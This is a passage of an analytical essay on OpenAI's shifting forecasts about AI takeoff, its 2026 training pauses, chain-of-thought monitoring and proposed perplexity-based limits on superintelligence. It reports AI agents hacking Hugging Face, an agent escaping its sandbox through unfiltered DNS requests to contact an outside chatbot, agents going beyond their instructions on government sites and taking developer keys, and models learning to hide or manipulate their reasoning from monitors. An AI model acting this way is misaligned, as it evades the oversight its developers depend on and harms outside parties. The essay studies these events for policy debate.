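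Altman had been predicting inertia since 2024, so this was mostly an admission about an old forecast. OpenAI had written in November 2025 that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant", and that the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it was "immense". Altman had also told The Indian Express that change in jobs "won't be as fast as some people in society predict", according to NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*. He was still confident in the technology, and said in the same conversation with Senra that the smartest models were roughly as smart as the smartest people and were about to move ahead.

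A faster takeoff and a slower economy can easily go together. Suppose that each year businesses close a fifth of the gap between the share of work AI could do and the share they use it for, and that AI improves very quickly:

| Year | Share of work AI could do | Share businesses use it for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| 2 | 40% | 7% | 33 |
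| 3 | 70% | 14% | 56 |
| 4 | 90% | 25% | 65 |

Businesses adopt AI faster every year but fall further behind what it can do. Someone who expected them to use AI as soon as it was good enough would be more disappointed the faster it improved. By Davidson's measure this is a fast takeoff, though it would appear in economic statistics much later.

This delay mostly doesn't affect AI research. In under three months, the time that agents ran for OpenAI's researchers rose from less than the researchers' own working time to three times that amount. Programming also suits the models unusually well. In April Altman guessed that Codex was perhaps 10% of the way to where he wanted it for other office work.

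Even so, habits change slowly at OpenAI too. The heaviest users there spent more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher. Altman told Senra that he still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open, although he has an AI that could make this unnecessary.

Slow adoption could still hold back capability by limiting OpenAI's revenue. The company needs customers to pay for the computing power its experiments require, and it had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing. If businesses buy AI much more slowly than investors expect, OpenAI may run short of chips for automated research.

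In November 2025 OpenAI described two schools of thought. AI might behave like a normal technology, giving people time to adapt, or superintelligence might both develop and spread at unprecedented speed. Altman's 2026 remarks describe a mixture, in which AI develops quickly but spreads slowly. Conventional policy might then cope with the effects on jobs for some years but have little influence over what happens inside the laboratories.

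Altman was grateful for the inertia, which he thought would make the transition "smoother and slower". It would certainly slow the transition at first. But he blamed the delay mostly on "a product failure", meaning that nobody had yet done for AI what the iPhone did for smartphones, and a company can fix a bad product. If somebody did so in year 4 of the table, and businesses closed four-fifths of the gap in a year instead of one-fifth, the share of work they used AI for would jump from 25% to 77%. Unused ability can accumulate, as unused chips can, and the longer it does, the less smooth the catching-up may be.

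## September to November 2026: calls for slowdowns and limits

On 6 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its AI research intern, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that it was a time for "extreme caution". Internal results had given him "a strong expectation" that AI could keep improving at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He thought the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the previous three, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

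In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had expected much the same events as Pachocki, but the two differed over how well people would cope. Pachocki shared Altman's hopes for new therapies and material abundance, but he thought developers and governments still had to ensure that the transition went well. Altman shared Pachocki's essay on social media, according to a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026). By the end of November, Altman was also calling for limits on superintelligence.

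### Monitoring gets harder

Pachocki was worried about control as well as speed. Researchers can train a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but they cannot be sure it will apply the same values in others. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Pachocki wrote, they followed a rule against manipulating people but went against the spirit of other values OpenAI had taught them.

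OpenAI's main way of catching such failures is chain-of-thought monitoring. Monitors check what a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem, looking for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, have made them much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

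This is a problem for iterative deployment, because researchers learn much less from a model's mistakes if they cannot see what led to them. Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

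### Heading for self-improvement anyway

Yet Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for developers as a whole, especially in the short term. But the field was heading that way, so he wanted developers both to steer the process, by strengthening alignment and keeping people involved, and to agree to slow it down.

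This position is coherent. A government can build weapons while negotiating a treaty to limit them, and without weapons it might have little influence over the treaty. But every leading developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, each will speed up while urging the others to slow down. OpenAI also had more choice than the talk of a path suggests. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematical research but had prioritized self-improvement and automated alignment research.

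He gave two further reasons for not simply stopping. Progress in safety had usually come from progress in capability, as chain-of-thought monitoring had come from reasoning models. People would also need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, first by securing critical computer systems within a "narrow window". He called defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but added that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

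The commentary on 虎嗅网 disputed both reasons, asking how OpenAI can trust an automated researcher to solve the monitoring problem if it cannot reliably monitor its models. People can partly address this by testing a new monitoring method, whether a human or an AI invented it, on deliberately misaligned models, as the Superalignment team had planned to do with its own tests. But such a test would miss any kind of deception that nobody had thought of, so much of the objection still stands.

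The commentary also described the argument from defence as arms-race logic, and predicted that only the part about going fast would ever be put into practice. OpenAI stopped training its latest models 19 days after the essay appeared.

### The September pause

OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest generation of models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The pause covered only internal development, so ChatGPT and the services for outside developers kept running.

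The incident behind it had happened five days earlier. An agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, was looking for information and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found that the sandbox did not properly filter requests to DNS, the internet's address system, and used them to contact a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than earlier ones but abandoned the training run, which had already penalised this kind of behaviour. It planned to start a new run with more alignment measures.

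Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connected the pause with other incidents that OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. In its document, OpenAI gives the sandbox escape as the reason for the pause, but the disclosures may have influenced the timing.

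OpenAI did not say how long the pause would last. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to need further pauses as AI developed. This was its second pause in three months. The first, in July, followed the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company was also moving resources to safety.

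OpenAI's policy in February 2023 was to go fast and slow down later. It had since slowed down twice, so it had acted on its promise. But it stopped because of accidents, and it stopped alone, whereas Altman had called for developers to slow down together. Accidents are a poor guide to takeoff speed, since AI could make research five times as fast without any agent leaving its sandbox.

The September pause probably slowed OpenAI's research loop for a while, because agents need tools to run experiments. Its lasting effect may have been smaller, because researchers who keep finding better methods during a pause can use all of them in the next training run. A two-month pause may therefore delay AI by much less than two months.

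### Perplexity

Dario Amodei had also called in September for developers to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that nobody had said how to measure the pace. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to measure it by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

To calculate it, take a text of *N* tokens that the model did not see in training. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then

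*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^*L*

Developers usually quote *L*, which they call the log-perplexity or loss. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Here are two invented models on a text of four tokens:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to token 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Token 2 | 25% | 50% |
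| Token 3 | 50% | 80% |
| Token 4 | 25% | 50% |
| **Loss** | 1.04 | 0.46 |
| **Perplexity** | 2.83 | 1.58 |

The weaker model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 2.83 equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019 and has tested models on internal code kept out of their training since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures follow from those losses if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

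| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The small steps add up over a longer text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 10 billion times as high as GPT-3.5 would.

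OpenAI's losses fell much faster in 2026 than before, and Pachocki thought a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. This acceleration makes the calm of earlier years, which Altman had cited as reassurance, a less reliable guide to the future.

Pachocki chose perplexity because he thought other training methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He admitted that publishing the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several metrics. He also quoted a member of METR who thought perplexity was a much better metric than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power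 more efficiently.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that, even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so its best guess is always correct and its perplexity is 1.67. The other gives the right answer 99% nine times and 1% once. It gets one question wrong, but its high confidence on the other nine gives it a lower (better) perplexity of 1.60.

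### Limits on superintelligence

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and Brockman built on it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

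Constantin reported two principles in the post. The first is that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

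They did not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Leaving out a number is forgivable in an opening proposal, since rivals are unlikely to accept one that OpenAI has chosen for them, but it is harder to excuse not saying who would enforce the limit, because Pachocki had named several possible enforcers in September. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), he asked labs in his November essay to agree on common tests and to check one another's safety claims. That is useful, but labs that all want to go faster may not be strict with each other.

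Altman and Brockman's main argument for shared rules was that careful labs would otherwise fall behind. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". A pause also sets a developer back further during a takeoff. A developer that pauses for two months while its rival continues falls about 2 points behind if AI improves by 10 points a year, but almost 7 if faster AI research has raised that rate to 40. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to keep going when a pause would be most valuable, unless they know that the others will stop too.

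Stanciuc also reported that Altman had recently told a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. He can hold both views if he means that OpenAI will pause anyway but that shared rules would make pausing easier and more common. But a lab that suspects its rivals of cheating gains nothing from their promises, and under the proposal each lab would measure its own models on its own code.

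Governments could provide the missing enforcement. In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. President Trump agreed that month with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety, but said the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". In China, the commentary on 虎嗅网 had argued that slowing down would mean never catching up, and that audits and mandatory standards would turn the leading companies' advantage into law. This argument works better against a general slowdown than against a fixed limit on capability, because under a fixed limit the leading companies would have to wait and Chinese companies could catch up.

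### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considered perplexity an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

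The first is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
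| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic saw the same effect in three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Developers can also change the score by reorganising training or reformatting the test. A developer close to the limit might, for example, leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. O’Shei (2026) added in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. This dependence is fairly easy to fix by measuring the loss per character on a text that all labs share, but someone would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would predict it far too well. Kaplan wrote that, for now, labs can compare only how fast their losses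 are falling, because each lab uses its own code.

Kaplan's most important objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's September essay supports both sides of this question. He wrote that better pretraining lets models think without words, so monitors cannot follow their reasoning. That is a good reason to limit pretraining in particular, since the reasoning that models learn through reinforcement learning is at least partly visible. But he also warned that a model trained hard enough to reach difficult goals may learn to bend its good values to fit them. Which danger is greater depends on how long chain-of-thought monitoring keeps working, and Pachocki was pessimistic about that.

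Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov thought far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so that a three-year takeoff would last six years. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

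Kaplan wanted to track several things instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the closest to a direct measure of takeoff. He also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Pachocki had always proposed perplexity "and other measurements", so the two men disagreed mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

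### From a speed limit to a ceiling

OpenAI's leaders had previously proposed limiting the growth of training compute, in February 2023, and the yearly growth of capability, that May. They now returned to the idea of slowing down together, which Altman had left out of "The Gentle Singularity". In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted democratic decisions about the bounds of AI systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Altman and Brockman now wrote that society must also decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

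A limit on perplexity would cover better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. Perplexity also has a unit, unlike "capability" in the May 2023 text. But a perplexity limit would not cover anything that happens after pretraining, as the capability limit would have.

A larger change is that the new limits apply to how capable AI is rather than how fast it grows. Suppose developers will reach the next limit in one year. If they have good enough monitoring by then, they can continue without delay. If the monitoring takes four years, they wait for three, and if nobody ever develops it, they never go further. A yearly limit on growth would slow them equally in all three cases, whether or not they could control the result.

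The new approach is better suited to preventing a loss of control, but it doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. If AI also does the safety research, developers might pass one limit after another within months, and society would have no more time to adapt than in any other fast takeoff. The new limits could also stop a takeoff altogether. OpenAI's leaders had rejected that option in May 2023, but Altman and Brockman now accepted that it might be necessary. Pachocki said more bluntly that "we must establish a stopping point" in an interview published on 7 December and quoted by The Rupture Brief.

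## Competing explanations for the changes

OpenAI's leaders feared fast takeoffs in 2023, Altman expected a manageable one in June 2025, and by November 2026 he and Brockman wanted limits on superintelligence. There are four plausible explanations. Research results may have changed what the leaders expected, the company's finances and contracts may have given them reasons to say certain things, they may have written for different readers, or they may have adjusted to politics in Washington. All four could be partly true, but some fit the timing of the changes much better than others.

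### New evidence

In mid-2023, an OpenAI research project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. He recalled in September 2026 that he and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking less about products or test scores than about the "sobering fact" that they would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime, and wondering how to alert people.

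If results like these shaped the leaders' forecasts, outsiders would often have heard a new forecast before they could see the reason for it. OpenAI did not release a reasoning model until September 2024, more than a year after that night. Some of Altman's later revisions came soon after new results. He called a fast takeoff more possible on a podcast that appeared about two weeks after OpenAI announced o3, and in February 2026 he expected a faster takeoff because AI was speeding up OpenAI's research.

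It is harder to explain why Altman predicted at Davos in January 2024, about six months after the night Pachocki describes, that AGI would change the world less than people thought. He may not have mentioned the new results because he wanted to keep them from rivals, but he could have kept the method secret without playing down its effects.

Altman and Pachocki may have had different things in mind. Altman was talking about AGI, and he still expected superintelligence to be intense. "In our lifetime" is also a loose forecast, which a young researcher could believe while expecting nothing dramatic for thirty years. Pachocki was looking back after three years, in an essay written to warn people, so he may remember the night as more solemn than it was.

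New evidence explains the changes in the forecasts better than it explains the calmer tone. Evidence that takeoff may be fast is no reason to sound calmer about it, yet Altman published "The Gentle Singularity," his most reassuring essay, five months after he said that a fast takeoff had become more possible.

### Money and contracts

Commercial and safety motives can lead to the same decision, as Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote. He says OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to keep it reliable for monitoring, but also to stop competitors from training models on it.

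A company that needs to raise enormous amounts of money benefits if investors think AGI is close and everyone else thinks it will be manageable. Altman's essays from September 2024 to June 2025 gave roughly that impression. The first appeared while OpenAI was trying to raise at least $6 billion, in the same year that news reports described his plan for trillions of dollars' worth of chip factories.

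"The Gentle Singularity" appeared during a difficult restructuring. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to become a fully for-profit company after pressure from regulators and critics, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025). It would instead turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reported that Microsoft had to approve the change, and that OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished by the end of the year. The companies announced their agreement on 28 October. Nine days later, OpenAI again called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic".

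That sequence is weak evidence of a commercial motive, though it looks suspicious, because OpenAI is so often raising money or negotiating. If it does so in eight months out of ten, then about eight out of ten essays would appear in those months even if money had no influence on them. Someone who initially thought a commercial motive 50% likely, and assumed that a commercially motivated essay would always appear in such a month, should raise that estimate only to about 56% after seeing an essay published in one.

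OpenAI also faced competing demands in 2025. Investors wanted growth, while the regulators and critics who opposed the restructuring wanted assurance that the company would keep to its mission. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Altman about both the restructuring and OpenAI's Charter, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025). OpenAI's promise in April to halt at the Critical threshold was unlikely to excite investors but might well have reassured a regulator. If commercial interest can explain both that promise and the soothing essay published two months later, it does little to predict what OpenAI would say.

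### The AGI clause

OpenAI had a more specific interest in the term "AGI" because a clause in its contract with Microsoft would end Microsoft's commercial rights once AGI arrived. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) described this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) documents several changes to the terms. OpenAI published the terms of October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the terms with what OpenAI's leaders were saying about AGI.

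| Date | Role of AGI in the contract | What the leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI licenses only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft | The Charter's definition applies |
| December 2024 (press report of a 2023 agreement) | AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can earn about $100 billion in profits | It will come sooner than most people think and matter less |
| October 2025 | An independent panel must confirm AGI. OpenAI then stops sharing revenue, but Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products through 2032 | The term is "hugely overloaded" |
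| April 2026 | None. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap | "Welcome to the AGI era" (September) |

Two events count against the explanation that OpenAI's leaders talked up AGI to put pressure on Microsoft. Brockman announced the AGI era more than four months after the clause was gone, when talking up AGI should no longer have served that purpose. And Altman declined to settle on a definition of AGI in a livestream on the day of the October 2025 agreement, even though OpenAI still stood to keep more of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI.

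The clause may have had the opposite effect and made the leaders careful with the term "AGI", which could start a dispute with their biggest backer. This fits the dates better, because Altman called the term "sloppy" and "overloaded" while it still had legal consequences, and Brockman used it freely afterwards. But GPT-6 Astra was much more capable than anything OpenAI had in 2025, which gave Brockman another good reason to use the term. Nothing the companies published about the clause concerns superintelligence or the speed of takeoff. The clause could have influenced what OpenAI called AGI, but it gave Altman no reason to predict a fast takeoff or a gentle one.

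### Readers and genre

The tone may have changed because the two texts are different kinds of document. "Planning for AGI and beyond" is a policy post, which has to cover audits, risks and commitments because employees and regulators will quote it back to the company. Omitting these topics from a personal essay such as "The Gentle Singularity" doesn't withdraw anything said about them earlier. If this explanation is right, company documents should have a more worried tone than Altman's other statements from the same period.

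| | Company documents | Altman's essays and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | OpenAI will act as if the risks are existential | "Lights out for all of us" is the worst case, and he is "very afraid" of fast takeoffs |
| **2025** | OpenAI will halt at the Critical threshold, and the risks are "potentially catastrophic" | The singularity will be "impressive but manageable" |
| **2026** | OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | A faster takeoff is "stressful and anxiety-inducing" (February), but the singularity will be "hugely positive" (July) |

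The prediction holds for 2025 and partly for 2026, but not for 2023, when Altman expressed as much worry in interviews as the company did in print. Genre therefore explains why "The Gentle Singularity" could omit the calls for audits and a slowdown, but not why Altman chose to write something reassuring. Personal essays can also carry warnings. Altman used his blog in 2015 to warn that progress might "go vertical", and Pachocki's warning of September 2026 was also a signed essay.

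Some of the difference between 2023 and 2025 may also come from a change in who wrote the company's texts. Sutskever and Leike wrote the July 2023 warning about extinction, and both left OpenAI the following May, shortly before it disbanded their team.

Altman's personal essays also overlap with his official work more than their format suggests. His written statement to the Senate in May 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, defined AGI in the same words as his February blog post. At the hearing he told senators that scientists were reporting two or three times their previous productivity, that robots would eventually make chips, and that the cost of AI would converge to the cost of energy. All three points reappeared a month later in "The Gentle Singularity", so part of the essay repeated a case he had already made to lawmakers while asking them to help America build more data centres and power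 plants.

### Politics

Altman's two appearances before the Senate, two years apart, show the clearest change in what he wanted from government. In May 2023 Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed a new government agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could take licences away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as whether it can copy itself and escape, with independent audits to confirm the results.

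Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a licensing scheme could cover something so vast. Altman replied that licences would be for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and not for existing models.

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (U.S. Senate (2025), official record). The other three witnesses, executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, each said yes when asked whether NIST, the government's standards institute, should set standards for AI. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*).

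The questions explain some of the contrast, since Kennedy had asked for proposals and Cruz had asked a leading question. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval either. When he asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". Altman also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on the level of risk.

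Even so, an agency that licenses developers and requires models to pass tests before release is a system of prior approval. Altman could have opposed prior approval for ordinary products and still supported it for the most dangerous systems, but he did not make that distinction to Cruz. In 2023 he had also tied licensing to the approach of AGI, and by January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, so by his own earlier reasoning the case for licences had become stronger.

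Altman told Schatz that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works." Later in the hearing, he gave the example that OpenAI often has to launch new features and models later in the EU because approval there takes so long. These delays do hurt users, but they have little to do with systems that might copy themselves and escape.

Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was doing his best "to represent his business and fit in with the vibes". By then President Trump had made it a priority to remove what he saw as barriers to AI innovation, and the committee's Republican chairman was attacking even voluntary standards. Altman wanted faster permits, so he had a strong incentive to agree with them. The timing fits this explanation, but Altman may also have changed his mind, as he said he had.

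Politics cannot explain the whole change in tone, because part of it came before the election that returned Trump to office. Altman played down the effects of AGI at Davos in January 2024 and published his optimistic essay *The Intelligence Age* that September.

### The warnings of 2026

In autumn 2026 the same administration still largely resisted binding rules on AI, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days after Pachocki called for "widely mandated safety bars", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China would not. Pachocki's call went against the administration's position, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI's leaders were still trying to fit in with Washington.

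A purely commercial explanation also fits poorly here, since a company that had softened its language to reassure investors probably would not announce that nobody was prepared for its products. Critics can answer that shared limits may suit a leading firm. If a developer had to spend $300 million proving that its safeguards were adequate before it could pass each limit, that would be 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion, but 30% for one that takes in $1 billion. The same suspicion applies to licensing in 2023. Altman told Kennedy that year that he had no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive can want his company to win even if he owns none of it.

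This explanation fits licences and audits, which cost small companies proportionally more. It fits a ceiling on capability less well, because a ceiling lets rivals catch up while the leader waits. A ceiling is more attractive to a company that fears falling behind, and some evidence supports that reading. Altman and Brockman published their proposal hours after Amodei had called for a "speed limit" and announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Competition with Anthropic may have affected the timing, but it is less likely to explain the idea, since Pachocki had already called for slowdowns in September.

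Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, offered a simpler reason for scepticism. He wrote that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". On this view, the warnings can be explained without a hidden commercial purpose, because a company risks almost nothing by giving them unless a law follows. Bessent's refusal even to consider a pause reduced that risk further. Bores was writing about the industry in general, but outsiders could test whether his claim applies to OpenAI by comparing what its lobbyists ask of legislators with what Pachocki asked for in public.

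OpenAI's own explanation is that careful companies would otherwise fall behind. In OpenAI's November post, Altman and Brockman defended commercial competition because it "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also accepted that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. They presented limits as a way to keep people in control without ending commercial or national competition. Pachocki had promised in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and the company paused training later that month. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because the company has to give something up, although this one followed an accident that OpenAI would have found hard to ignore.

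New evidence explains these warnings best. By September, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, its monitoring was becoming less reliable, and its researchers were handing much more of their work to AI. Its leaders may also have had other motives, but these developments alone would have justified more caution.
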